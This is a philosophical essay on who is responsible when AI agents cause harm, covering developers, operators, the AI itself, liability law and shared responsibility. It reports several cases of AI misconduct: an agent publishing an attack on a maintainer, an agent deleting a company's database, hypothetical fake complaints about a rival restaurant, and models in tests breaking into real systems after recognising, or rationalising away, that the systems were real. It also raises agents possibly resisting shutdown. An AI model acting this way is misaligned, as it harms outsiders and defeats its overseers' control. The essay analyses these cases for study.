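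Human annotators often chose against the principles even when the principles agreed. They did so in 28.9% of such pairs in the Anthropic data. In the Peking data, they did so in 14.4% of pairs for general preferences, 14.0% when judging safety and 20.0% when judging helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrariness, which is probably too harsh, because the annotators had not worked from those 21 principles and some of the disagreements may be GPT-4o's mistakes. GPT-4o went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, but it was being compared with its own judgments.

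When principles conflicted, the annotators of the Anthropic data tended to favour rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism over obedience or protecting free speech. They would presumably have marked down MJ Rathbun's attack on Scott Shambaugh. But no principle took priority every time, so a model trained on their choices would learn tendencies that nobody had written down.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a longer list of principles would not remove the problem, because someone still has to decide which facts matter, how broadly to read a principle and how much weight to give it. Razeghi draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation, in which a general rule gets a definite meaning only when someone applies it to a case. A model given an unclear request can ask a question, try an answer, refuse or offer something more limited,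 and each option applies the principles differently.

Many tests check which of two ready-made responses a model prefers, so they cannot show how often the model would have asked a question when writing its own. Razeghi shows that if every response gets a score for badness between 0 and 1, the average score of the ready-made responses and that of the model's own can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two sets. That distance is 0 when the sets are distributed identically and 1 when they have nothing in common. A developer that has tested its agent only on old chatbot answers may therefore know very little about what the agent will do with a restaurant's account.

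Discretion of this kind weakens the defence that the developer gave its model good principles and the model misapplied them, because the developer chose the interpreter, how much guidance it got and whether anyone reviewed the results. OpenAI makes a related argument for detailed policies in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It argues that if the only rule were to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate and the model would make all the decisions.

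### Intended, tolerated and unnoticed defaults

How much blame a developer deserves for a default depends on what it knew about it.

Developers choose some defaults deliberately. OpenAI describes its written defaults as the model's "best guess" where nobody has stated a preference, and it chose them for reasons that anyone can ask it to defend. But a developer can intend a default without intending the harm it occasionally causes. If a model assumes that a traveller would prefer a non-stop flight, and the traveller overspends as a result, the developer did nothing wrong, because the assumption was reasonable. A developer that trained its model to raise ratings by whatever means worked, however, would be almost as blameworthy for the fake complaints as if it had ordered them.

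With other defaults, the developer finds an unwanted tendency in testing and releases the model anyway. Every developer does this to some extent. OpenAI tested how well its models complied with the Model Spec and reported 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. The tests also cover tone and personality, so these percentages don't measure rates of harm. But they show that a developer can know in some detail where its models fall short and still offer them to the public.

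A developer wrongs nobody by tolerating a wordy model, but tolerating one that invents complaints about strangers is much worse, especially if the developer could have fixed the problem or warned operators and did neither. A developer can therefore deserve more blame for a default it tolerated than for one it intended. The restaurant's rival, who never agreed to use the model, also has a stronger grievance than a customer who accepted the model's known faults for a lower price.

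The third kind of default goes unnoticed. Askell and colleagues explain how one can arise. Suppose Anthropic trained Claude always to recommend professional help when someone discusses their emotions, even when this doesn't serve the person. Claude might learn more broadly that it is the kind of entity that cares more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to, which could change how it behaves on unrelated tasks. Nobody would have intended that result, and perhaps nobody would have tested for it.

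Whether the developer is to blame then depends on how hard it looked for unintended effects. A developer that knows narrow lessons can have broad effects should test beyond the subject of the lesson. If it tested with reasonable care and still missed something, it isn't to blame for the first harm. If it never tested, it was negligent. If it suspected a problem and avoided the test to keep selling the model, it resembles the evasive restaurant owner, and its ignorance is hardly an excuse.

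Blaming developers only for what they actually knew would penalise those that investigate. Anthropic's *Alignment* page, for instance, lists an October 2026 report on unintended actions the company observed during its evaluations and its own use of Claude. Having published it, Anthropic can no longer say that it had not noticed those tendencies. A competitor that never looked could truthfully say that, but its failure to look should not reduce its blame.

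In Rathbun's case, outsiders don't know which model wrote the post, so they can't say which kind of default produced it. But the attack has been public since February 2026, and since then any developer could have tested what its models do when a maintainer rejects their work.

### Training and authorship

Developers can object that training a model is not the same as writing its behaviour. A programmer who writes "delete the volume" has decided that the program will delete the volume, but a developer who trains a model by rewarding some responses over others cannot predict its choices from the training. This is close to Matthias's reason for thinking that makers of learning machines lack control over them.

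Experiments by Buyl and colleagues give this objection some support. The researchers trained a reward model, a program that scores responses, on the human comparisons, then used its scores to train the language model Llama-3 8B. To compare priorities, they counted how often each model ranked a pair of principles in the opposite order from the humans. On the Anthropic data, the reward model disagreed with the humans on 14.3% of pairs. The language model disagreed on 69.0% before this training and 71.2% afterwards, a difference well within the margin of error. The reward model had learned the humans' priorities fairly well, but training on its scores did not bring the language model's priorities closer to them.

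This was a small model in an academic experiment, so large developers may do better, but OpenAI acknowledges similar problems. It says that training can accidentally teach behaviour that contradicts its Model Spec and can never cover every situation. It also says that a model may give the right responses in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently elsewhere.

This excuse fails because blame does not require authorship. Someone who trains guard dogs is not the author of any bite but is still to blame for selling a dog that they know attacks postal workers. Sparrow's comparison with parents fails for the same reason. Parents cannot put a child through thousands of trial situations, discard the versions that behave badly and sell copies of the one that passes. Unreliable training reduces a developer's control over what a model is like, but the developer still decides how thoroughly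 to test the model and whether to release it.

The copy of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* online in late November 2026 describes the document as directly shaping Claude's behaviour, but warns that the behaviour might not always match it. A company that takes credit for the good parts of a model's character cannot easily deny responsibility for the rest. This does not settle whether the model's defaults express the company's own values.

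### Work that passed through many hands

Another objection is that no one person at the developer shaped the default. Thousands of annotators may have compared responses, other companies may have supplied data, and the people who wrote the training text had no idea that anyone would use it this way. According to OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text to the Model Spec, its rules for how its models should behave, and nobody can keep the full set of behaviours, the training process and the consequences in their head.

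This is a good defence for most of the individuals. An annotator who preferred a bold answer to a timid one is not to blame when a model later makes a slightly too risky change to someone's database.

Blaming the annotators is a poor defence for the company, which organised their work. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers as saying they largely let crowdworkers use their own intuitions about what was helpful and harmful, hoping that varied data would be worth as much as a smaller, more carefully checked set. They also report that OpenAI once selected annotators partly for their agreement with its own researchers. In both cases, the company decided whose judgment would shape the model. These decisions may have been sensible, but the companies made them and can explain them.

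The objection has more force when several companies train the same model in turn. One might release a model whose weights anyone can download, and another might retrain it to be more aggressive in sales. The second company also shapes the defaults, so it counts as a developer. If its training created the tendency to attack rivals, the first company is not to blame for that tendency. But if the tendency was there from the start, the second company should have tested for it and the first should have warned about it.

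### Models with no particular purpose

The developer of a general-purpose model may object that it could not have foreseen the model's use in a restaurant. Unlike the maker of a lawnmower, who knows that people will use it to cut grass, the developer doesn't know whether a customer will use the model to write poetry or run a warehouse.

The developer needs to foresee the kinds of action an agent can take, but not each customer that might use it, such as a restaurant. There are far fewer kinds of action than possible customers. In October 2025, OpenAI listed several such actions, including spending money, sending emails, deleting files and expanding access to systems or data. It gave the example of a misunderstood request in which a user asks for a tidier desktop and loses all the files on it. When a different company's model deleted PocketOS's database six months later, the general danger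 was already known in the industry.

The developer of a general-purpose model can't fully know the circumstances in which it will be used. Deleting a file is routine in one company and a disaster in another, and OpenAI points out that a model rarely knows a user's full situation or what safeguards exist outside the conversation. The operator usually knows more. Because the developer's knowledge is limited, it has a reason to train its models to prefer reversible steps and to check the circumstances before taking irreversible ones. If the developer did this and an operator deliberately turned the caution off for a use the developer had no reason to expect, the objection largely succeeds.

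### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law is about to make some of these excuses less useful in court. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, into national law. The directive requires manufacturers to pay for certain harms from defective products even if nobody proves they were at fault, and it expressly treats software as a product. It covers products that reach the market after that date. Models released earlier generally remain under a 1985 directive, and it is disputed whether that directive covers software.

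Under the new directive, a product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after release. Under the directive's recitals, which guide its interpretation, a manufacturer who designs a product with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. A manufacturer is therefore unlikely to avoid liability by arguing that it didn't write the behaviour. A model's developer can also be liable as the maker of a component when another company builds the model into its own product.

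A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though member states may restrict this defence. The defence resembles the moral excuse for unnoticed defaults but is much narrower. A developer that tested with reasonable care and missed a discoverable tendency would not be to blame, but it could still have to pay.

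The directive also leaves out many harms that AI agents cause. It lets individuals claim compensation only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The rival restaurant could not claim for its lost customers, PocketOS could not claim for its business data, and Shambaugh could not claim for damage to his reputation alone.

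## The case for blaming the AI system itself

The developer, the booking company and the restaurant owner can all say that they never chose to invent complaints about a rival. The AI agent did choose to, in whatever sense software chooses anything. If a human assistant had written the complaints, most people would blame the assistant first.

### What an agent needs to deserve blame

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List sets three conditions an agent must meet to be fit to be held responsible. It must be able to judge whether its options are right or wrong, and to respond appropriately to those judgments. It must have the information those judgments require, or reasonable access to it. It must also control which option it takes. The second and third are versions of the knowledge and control conditions. People usually assume that adult humans meet the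 first, which List calls moral agency.

Moral agency requires more than pursuing goals. List defines an intentional agent as one that has something like beliefs about how things are, something like desires about how they should be, and the ability to act on the two together. A cat that steals fish meets this definition, but nobody thinks it did wrong, because it can't consider whether stealing is wrong. A restaurant agent that only pursued a higher rating, by whatever means worked, would likewise be an intentional agent but not a moral one.

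List also warns against blaming an AI system just because no one else can be blamed. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which few humans bear any responsibility, but that doesn't make the hurricane responsible.

### Corporations as a precedent

People who think it absurd to hold software responsible often already hold companies responsible, and List argues that they are right to. Economists explain a firm's behavior by its goals, and they could not explain it nearly as well without treating the firm as an agent. List reasons that if a description is indispensable for explaining how something behaves, that is a provisional reason to believe the description. The pedestrians on a street at a given moment are not an agent by this test, because treating them as one explains nothing.

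List's main example, taken from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the ferry company, but the courts never held anyone responsible to a degree that matched the disaster. List thinks holding the company itself responsible might have avoided this gap. In *Group Responsibility* (2019), he argues that such responsibility exists over and above that of the company's members and can't be reduced to theirs.

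A well-organised company can bear responsibility because it can assess its own conduct, for example through an ethics committee or a compliance department, and outsiders can give it moral reasons to change course. Pettit calls such a company "conversable". List sees no reason in principle why a computer could not be conversable too, since agency can exist in brains, organisations or electronics. He suggests that a corporation is already a kind of AI system with people as its hardware. He does not claim that any existing AI system meets his conditions.

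One objection to comparing AI systems with companies is that a company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because its employees can, and an AI system has no employees. List replies that the whole must respond to reasons, but how it does so doesn't matter. The human brain supports his reply better than the corporation does, because people can tell right from wrong even though no single brain cell can. But the philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison, arguing that neither robots nor collectives are morally responsible.

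### Whether current systems qualify

Modern language models are conversable, at least in the everyday sense. If someone asks one why a restaurant shouldn't post fake complaints about a competitor, it will explain who would suffer and why that is unfair. MJ Rathbun apologised after people objected to its attack on Scott Shambaugh, and the agent that deleted PocketOS's database could list the rules it had broken.

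However, both agents produced the right judgment only after acting against it. List's first condition also requires an agent to respond to its judgments, and a model's actions are better evidence of whether it does so than what it writes afterwards.

Some evidence comes from 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' systems during testing, as Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports. The incidents Anthropic described involved three models, which behaved differently once there were signs that the systems were real. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the oldest model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that the systems were real in all four of its runs and carried on. The second model worked out that its conduct would be wrong if the setting were real, then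 convinced itself that it wasn't. The newest, an unreleased research model, concluded that its target was real and stopped without being told to.

If these models had been human testers, they would have had a good excuse at first, because Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access. The tester who realised the truth and continued would have lost that excuse. Anthropic says that Opus 4.7 took the real systems to be part of the challenge, which would excuse a human only slightly. The research model did what a reasonably conscientious person would have done, though later than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

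In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed a fairly generous standard for how consistently a moral agent must respond to reasons. The agent must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a regular and intelligible pattern across many possible situations, but need only act on them in some. Many blameworthy people know what they should do and seldom do it. A model that reliably identified moral reasons and sometimes acted on them would come close to meeting this standard, which makes the standard the best basis for saying that some current systems qualify as moral agents. A model would not come close if its moral judgment changed whenever someone reworded a request.

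### Consciousness, free will and punishment

In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in *PNAS*, Killoran and Park (2026) say that responsibility requires intention, moral understanding and the capacity for repair. They deny that AI systems have these, because the systems optimise mathematical functions and probabilities rather than moral values. This reason is insufficient, because a human brain can also be described entirely as cells exchanging chemical signals, and that doesn't show that the person understands nothing. Killoran and Park need to identify something that blame requires and machines lack.

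If AI systems lack something that blame requires, it is most likely consciousness. Someone who has never felt anything might learn which acts people call cruel, much as a colour-blind person can learn which fruit people call red, without understanding what makes cruelty bad. When we blame someone, we also seem to demand remorse, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes as a "pained moral perception" of one's own wrong. A system that feels nothing cannot feel remorse in this sense.

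In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) tentatively argues that companies and other group agents are not conscious, but he thinks they can still be responsible. Someone who thinks blame requires consciousness can agree that companies lack it and conclude that blaming a company is only a convenient way of talking about its staff. Comparing AI systems to companies therefore can't settle whether an AI system can be blamed. People who think blame requires consciousness also can't be certain that every AI system lacks it, because there is no agreed test for consciousness.

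The objection from free will starts from the fact that an AI system got its dispositions from training. That alone doesn't distinguish AI systems from people, who did not choose their genes or upbringing. List (2024) raised the same issue about organisations in a talk, *Do Group Agents Have Free Will?* His book *Why Free Will Is Real* (2019) defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting action. Nothing in that definition excludes a machine.

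Derk Pereboom imagines neuroscientists who program a man from birth to reason selfishly, so that as an adult he decides to commit a murder. Many people hesitate to blame him, although he acts for his own reasons. Pereboom concludes that nobody deserves blame, because the ordinary causes of our actions are no more under our control than the neuroscientists are under the man's. Others think deliberate programming excuses the man in a way that ordinary causes would not. On either view, an AI system whose developer trained it to be ruthless would not deserve blame.

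But developers rarely plan the choices a system makes without instructions. If the tendency to invent complaints emerged from training without anyone intending or noticing it, it looks more like the result of a bad upbringing than of manipulation by a neuroscientist. That weakens the excuse that someone else planned the system's behavior, and leaves only the general doubt about whether anyone deserves blame.

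Sparrow's requirement that punishment involve suffering would excuse companies as well as machines, yet courts punish companies. The legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy, quoted in Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), argues that it would be unreasonable to treat corporations as criminals but exempt AI systems, which imitate human attributes much better. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, quoted in the same paper, observe that corporations take the punishment of other corporations very seriously.

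Hallevy overlooks why fining a company works. The company has money, and its managers want to keep it. Deleting the restaurant's agent would stop that agent, but it would deter others only if they cared about being deleted. Developers might be able to train them to care, but they might then resist being switched off, which is one of the outcomes safety researchers most want to avoid.

### Duties and personhood without blame

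Some philosophers want to assign responsibilities to AI systems without settling whether the systems can deserve blame. Hyungrae Noh proposes that programmers, users and developers share a duty to address the harm an AI system causes, even if nobody intended or expected it. According to Pusan National University, Noh extends this duty to AI systems that are autonomous enough. The purpose of the duty is to correct errors quickly and prevent them from recurring.

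On this approach, the restaurant's agent should delete the fake complaints and tell the owner what it did. This makes sense because an agent can undo some mistakes in seconds, long before a human hears about them. Rathbun's apology was a partial attempt at repair, but the attack stayed online. It is less clear why an agent would have a duty to repair harm. If it fails to do so and nobody can blame it, the natural complaint is that its developer should have built a better agent. Noh's proposal may therefore work best as a requirement on how people design agents.

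*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* takes the more radical view that personhood is a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society grants because doing so is useful. It argues that a society can grant some of these without the rest. A society might sanction an AI agent without giving it a vote, or hold it culpable without deciding whether it is conscious.

Maritime law offers a precedent, since a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay for damage it caused. The rule exists because shipowners are often abroad or hidden behind other companies while the ship is in the harbour, not because anyone believes the ship is conscious. An AI agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers might similarly keep running after its owner was gone, and a court could seize its money or shut down its software.

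To be sanctioned, an agent needs what the paper calls an address, a stable identity through which people can find it and hold it to its obligations. Rathbun shows how difficult this could be. Its owner was anonymous, so it resembles the ship with a distant owner. It had a name, a blog and accounts that a website could close, but no known money, and its owner said it switched among several companies' models. If a court seized one of those models, many other people would lose something they used, and the agent could continue with another model.

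The proposal also replaces the question of whether an AI system deserves blame with the question of whether it is useful to treat it as culpable. Its defenders would say that the first question has no separate answer, because they think communities confer all personhood. But a court can arrest and sell a ship without thinking that the ship behaved badly, so sanctions can be imposed without blame.

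### What blaming is for

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) asks what people would lose if they could not blame AI systems. Philosophers have proposed several purposes for blame, and blaming an AI agent suits some of these purposes better than others.

| Purpose | Between people | With an AI agent as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Fear of blame or punishment discourages wrongdoing | Has no effect unless the agent tries to avoid blame or its consequences |
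| Moral learning | Other people's reactions make someone more alert to moral reasons | The agent may adjust within a task or keep notes, but lasting change usually requires retraining |
| Remorse | The wrongdoer comes to feel the wrong as the victim does | The agent can apologise, perhaps without feeling anything |
| Protest | The victim rejects the idea that such treatment is acceptable | Other people can still hear and support the protest |
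| Working out norms | Disputes reveal what people expect of each other | People can do this whether or not the agent takes part |
| Retribution | The wrongdoer suffers because they deserve to | Pointless if the agent can't suffer or deserve to |

Blame works best on an AI system as protest and as a way to work out norms, because these purposes don't depend much on the target. When Shambaugh wrote about Rathbun's attack, he reached programmers who were deciding how agents should behave in their projects, which would have been worthwhile even if Rathbun had understood nothing. Deterrence and moral learning work better when people blame the developer or operator, who can change the agent.

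Gogoshin assumes that AI systems can't deserve blame but denies that this is a new crisis, because philosophers have long doubted whether humans can deserve it either. Gogoshin argues that we should resist the urge for retribution and focus on encouraging responsible behaviour and getting people to take responsibility. For those aims, the humans and agendas behind an AI system matter more than how opaque it is.

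The doubt about whether anyone deserves blame is hard to limit to machines. If nobody deserves blame, neither does a developer that knowingly sold a dangerous model, and the remaining task is to decide whom to hold accountable to get better results. Readers who reject that conclusion can still use Gogoshin's list of purposes, which suggests that little would be lost if no one could blame the restaurant's agent, as long as people could still blame whoever was careless with it.

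### Public blame as evidence

People do blame AI systems, and social scientists have often dismissed this as scapegoating, in which powerful people escape scrutiny because the public is angry at something else. Killoran and Park agree that it would be a mistake to hold the system responsible. But they argue that the blame contains information about what went wrong, and they sort it into three kinds:

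- **Ignorance:** People blame a system because they can't tell how it reached its decision. This suggests that its makers or operators failed to explain it.
- **Diminished control:** People complain that the system overruled or ignored them. This suggests that someone gave it authority that humans should have kept.
- **Condemnation:** People think the system did something that nobody should do. This suggests that its design, training or use allowed a breach of shared moral standards.

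Killoran and Park begin with a lawsuit that families of deceased patients filed against the insurer UnitedHealth in 2023. The families allege that an algorithm denied care that doctors had approved. They also allege that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate but kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision, using the algorithm only as a guide. A patient who complained that "the computer overruled my doctor" would be saying that people had less control over the decision, which would be a good reason to find out how much freedom the reviewers had.

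The categories suggest where to investigate, but Killoran and Park don't test whether they identify the right culprit. Public reactions can be badly informed, as when commenters took Rathbun's side after going straight to its blog. The diminished-control category also fits the owner of a misbehaving agent better than its victims, since neither Shambaugh nor the rival restaurant ever controlled the agent involved. Victims like these would probably express condemnation, the broadest category and so the least helpful in locating the fault.

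### Company or system

The 2026 incident at OpenAI leaves few candidates for blame other than the company and its models. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that OpenAI was testing its own models, so it was the developer, the operator and the user, and no customer had given a vague instruction. Blame is harder to assign in Anthropic's incidents, because an outside firm, Irregular, supplied the test environment and both companies missed the fault in it.

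Many headlines presented the AI system as the culprit. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), for example, uses the phrase "went rogue", which suggests a trusted employee turning bad. But a company that tests a model's hacking ability in a closed environment has already foreseen that the model might harm outsiders if it got out. OpenAI called the incident unprecedented, but novelty does not fully excuse the company, just as it did not fully excuse Rathbun's operator. If OpenAI took every reasonable precaution, however, either the models are to blame or no one is.

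Anthropic wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", and placed this in a tradition of investigating failures without blaming anyone. The philosopher Elinor Mason, whose work Gogoshin discusses, argues that people can become responsible for an act they didn't fully control by voluntarily taking responsibility for it, but only if the act was their own. Anthropic's statement could make it responsible in this way only if what Claude did was also something Anthropic did. That is plausible if a company acts partly through its software, as it does through its staff. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) makes the compatible argument that responsibility gaps in AI reduce either to the problem of many hands or to the responsibility of collective agents.

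Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, writes that the answer would be clear if a person had broken in, but that nobody can yet say who is liable when an agent does. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), thinks AI companies are often in the best position to bear primary responsibility. She adds that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light, without examining the inside of a model. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents, though the head of Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's models broke into, has no plans to sue.

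### Whether blaming the system excuses people

Killoran and Park worry that if the public accepts AI systems as culprits, companies will use "autonomous decision-making" as a defence. Air Canada came close to this when it argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. Developers have a reason not to blame their own models, because customers may forgive a badly run test more easily than an untrustworthy product. Anthropic described its incidents as closer to a failure of the test setup and operations than a failure of the model's alignment. An operator that only rents a model doesn't have this reason to defend it.

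List replies that blaming the system need not reduce anyone else's blame. If two burglars rob a house together, the arrest of the second doesn't make the first any less guilty. People who run an AI system, authorise its use or design it remain responsible for how they do so, even if the system is responsible too. List is right about what people deserve, but others don't always judge them that way. In Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, participants punished players much less for an unfair choice when someone else had made it.

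The reply also doesn't work for compensation, because the total owed is fixed. If a court ordered an AI agent to pay the rival restaurant from its own account, the booking company would owe that much less. A company could exploit this by giving a risky agent legal personhood and very little money. List proposes licensing AI systems for high-stakes work only if they are fit to be held responsible or their legal representatives take on full responsibility, with insurance or other funds behind them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, since there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that an agreement to transfer responsibility fills a gap only if there is already an independent reason to hold the group responsible. Signing such an agreement can oblige a careful person to pay without making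 them guilty.

Recognising an AI system as a responsible agent could still reduce other people's blame if it were reasonable for them to trust the system. This reduction wouldn't depend on dividing a fixed amount of blame. An employer who entrusts the accounts to an honest, experienced bookkeeper is less to blame for a theft than one who leaves cash with a stranger, because it was reasonable to trust the bookkeeper. If AI agents became as dependable as good employees, operators could reasonably trust them with more, and would deserve less blame when an agent did something terrible. For now, an agent's ability to explain why deleting a database would be wrong does not by itself make it reasonable for an operator to trust the agent with access to it.

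## The view that several parties are responsible at once

If the restaurant owner, the booking company and the model's developer were all careless, all three are to blame for the fake complaints, and none of them can use the others' carelessness as an excuse.

Some philosophers go further and hold several people responsible even when nobody was careless. On their view, someone is responsible for harms that seemed to be nobody's fault.

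### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. He used the example to illustrate what he called agent-regret, the particular sorrow of having done the harm oneself, which a bystander does not feel however upsetting the accident is. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), uses the same example to argue that the driver must answer for the accident even if he took proper care and could not have foreseen it.

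An eyewitness can describe the accident, but only the driver can give his reasons for taking that road at that speed and say what he did to avoid hitting anyone. Kiener proposes that a person is answerable for a harm if two things are true:

- The person caused the harm or contributed to it.
- The person already had a duty to guard against harm of that kind.

Both are true of the lorry driver, since everyone who drives has a duty to guard against hitting pedestrians. The condition requires only that he had this duty, so he meets it even though he fulfilled the duty. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability.

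Kiener borrows the word "strict" from law, but his idea differs from strict liability, under which even a careful manufacturer has to pay. The driver owes the child's parents an answer, and if the answer shows that he was careful, they have no grounds to blame him. The answer can be as short as that he did his best and could not have prevented the accident. Kiener thinks the parents are entitled to hear this from the driver himself even if they already know it.

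Kiener's argument builds on a claim by the legal philosopher John Gardner that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had good reason to take the children to the beach today but couldn't now has a reason to do the next best thing, such as going tomorrow or at least apologising. The driver's precautions failed to prevent harm, so Kiener asks what the next best thing would be for him. He clearly shouldn't shrug and call the child unlucky, because that would insult the parents and add to the harm. He can avoid this by acknowledging his part and explaining himself. Kiener concludes that answerability is the best account of what the driver owes, though he admits that his argument is not conclusive.

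### An abundance of responsible people

Kiener then replaces the driver with a self-driving car. Carol designs its software to speed up when the road looks clear. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. On a foggy day, the sensors register a brief break in the fog as a clear road, the car accelerates, and it skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan both contributed to it and both had a duty to guard against crashes, so Kiener holds that both are answerable. The same goes for any testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants whose work contributed. He concludes that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap.

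A person is no less responsible for a harm when others are responsible for it too. Kiener quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, who wrote that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death, though neither is solely responsible.

The case is harder if it took both bullets to kill the man. The philosopher Sara Bernstein argues that responsibility is proportionate to causal contribution, but theories of causation differ on how much each assassin contributed. Each contributed less than when one bullet was enough if causing something means supplying the energy for it, but more if it means making a difference, because the man would have lived had either of them not fired. Kiener's view doesn't depend on settling this, because a person either is answerable or isn't.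 The size of a contribution affects only how strong the duty to answer is and whom to ask first.

The view's weak point is the duty to guard against the harm. Everyone knows that cars can hit people, so Carol and Dan's duty is easy to specify. When an AI system makes a choice that nobody considered, it is less clear whose duty covered it. The uninformed restaurant owner, who bought an agent to reply to reviews, may have had no duty to guard against posts about rivals. Kiener assumes that everyone who develops or uses AI must guard against the risks normally associated with the activity. As with the knowledge condition, this raises the question of how specifically to describe the risk. A very broad description would make almost everyone involved answerable for almost any harm.

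### Too many people to ask

Kiener thinks an abundance of responsibility creates a dilemma. If hundreds of people are answerable for a crash, the victims cannot in practice question them all, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

When several parties are responsible for the same harm, it can be unfair to single one out. One solution is for a company to volunteer to take responsibility, so that others can fairly demand answers from it. Critics object that people cannot create responsibility just by declaring it. Kiener can reply that the company was already answerable, and that its declaration only gives others permission to demand answers from it first.

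The dilemma is also less severe than it looks, because choosing whom to ask first is not arbitrary if there is a good reason for the choice. PocketOS's customers, for example, had a good reason to start with the company they had paid.

In *Mind the Gap* (2022), the philosopher Trystan Goetze argues that computing professionals should take responsibility for what their systems do, even when they are not to blame, because they are in a relationship of "moral entanglement" with those systems. Parents whose toddler breaks a neighbour's window usually apologise and offer to pay, even if they were watching the child properly, because what the child does is bound up with their role as parents. Goetze thinks that what a system does is similarly bound up with its makers' professional role. This explains why it sounds inadequate for a developer to tell a victim only that "we tested it properly". The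 argument doesn't extend easily to users, because someone who types one sentence into an app has no comparable role.

### Whether an answer is enough

David Shoemaker denies that the lorry driver is answerable. For Shoemaker, people are answerable only for what reflects their judgment, and the accident doesn't reflect the driver's. The driver doesn't endorse any reason for hitting the child, and he has no reason, looking back, to drive differently. On this view, he may owe the parents kindness and an explanation, but he isn't responsible for the death.

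Kiener replies that a responsibility gap exists only if responsibility is both missing and needed. Nobody is responsible for the movements of the planets, but this isn't a gap, because nobody needs to be. So even if strict answerability isn't real responsibility, a fair and workable practice of answering for harm might leave no need for anything else. Blame would still be appropriate when the answers revealed that someone was at fault. Kiener challenges those who think there is a gap to say what else would be needed.

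The reply still leaves the harm unrepaired, because a frank explanation will not bring back the customers the rival restaurant lost. It also does not address the shortfall in blame when ten people were each slightly careless. It works best where everyone took proper care, since blame would then be undeserved and nobody should want it.

Strict answerability has a practical advantage whether or not it counts as responsibility. Because Kiener's duty to answer doesn't depend on fault, a developer would have to explain what it did before anyone had shown it did something wrong. If people had to answer only for their faults, the developer could refuse to discuss its testing on the grounds that the testing was adequate, and outsiders would have no way to check.

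### Many hands and shared injustice

The political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the phrase "the problem of many hands" in 1980 for the difficulty of saying which officials are responsible for a government policy. Philip Pettit later described cases with "no hands", in which an organisation is responsible for something but none of its members is. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees (2009) consider both conclusions premature and fault the method used to reach them.

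Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, looks beyond past faults and draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's work on sweatshops. Shoppers can say that they didn't know about the conditions, managers that they followed instructions, and factory owners that competition left them no choice. Young argued that everyone who takes part in a system that produces injustice shares responsibility for changing it, and that what each person should do depends on their position and power. This includes the exploited workers, who understand the problem well and have the strongest motive to solve it. For Young, this kind of responsibility is a task for the future and does not imply blame.

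Buddeberg finds a close parallel in the people who label training data for AI systems. These people, many of them in East Africa and South-East Asia, often work long hours for very low pay. She also draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people share a duty to discover problems and discuss them publicly, even before anyone has the job of solving them.

Her subject is injustice in how people build and use AI, but Young's model also suits harms that accumulate from many small choices. Suppose that millions of people ask an agent to book "somewhere nice for dinner", and that it tends to pick large chains. No single booking wrongs anyone, but over a few years many small restaurants close. It makes more sense to ask the developer to measure the tendency, the booking companies to correct for it, and the restaurants to report its effects than to blame any one diner.

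The model is less useful after a single serious incident. For example, it does not settle who should compensate the rival restaurant for the fake complaints. A duty that everyone shares is also easy to leave to others, although Young's emphasis on power puts the heaviest demands on large companies. Buddeberg points out that AI, unlike cheap clothes, is now almost impossible to avoid, which limits what anyone can reasonably ask of ordinary users.

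### Voids, fragments and dictators

Ideally, every part of a bad outcome would have someone responsible for it, and everyone responsible would be responsible for the same parts. Braham and van Hees proved in *Voids or Fragmentation* (2018) that no group can guarantee both unless one member can dictate the result.

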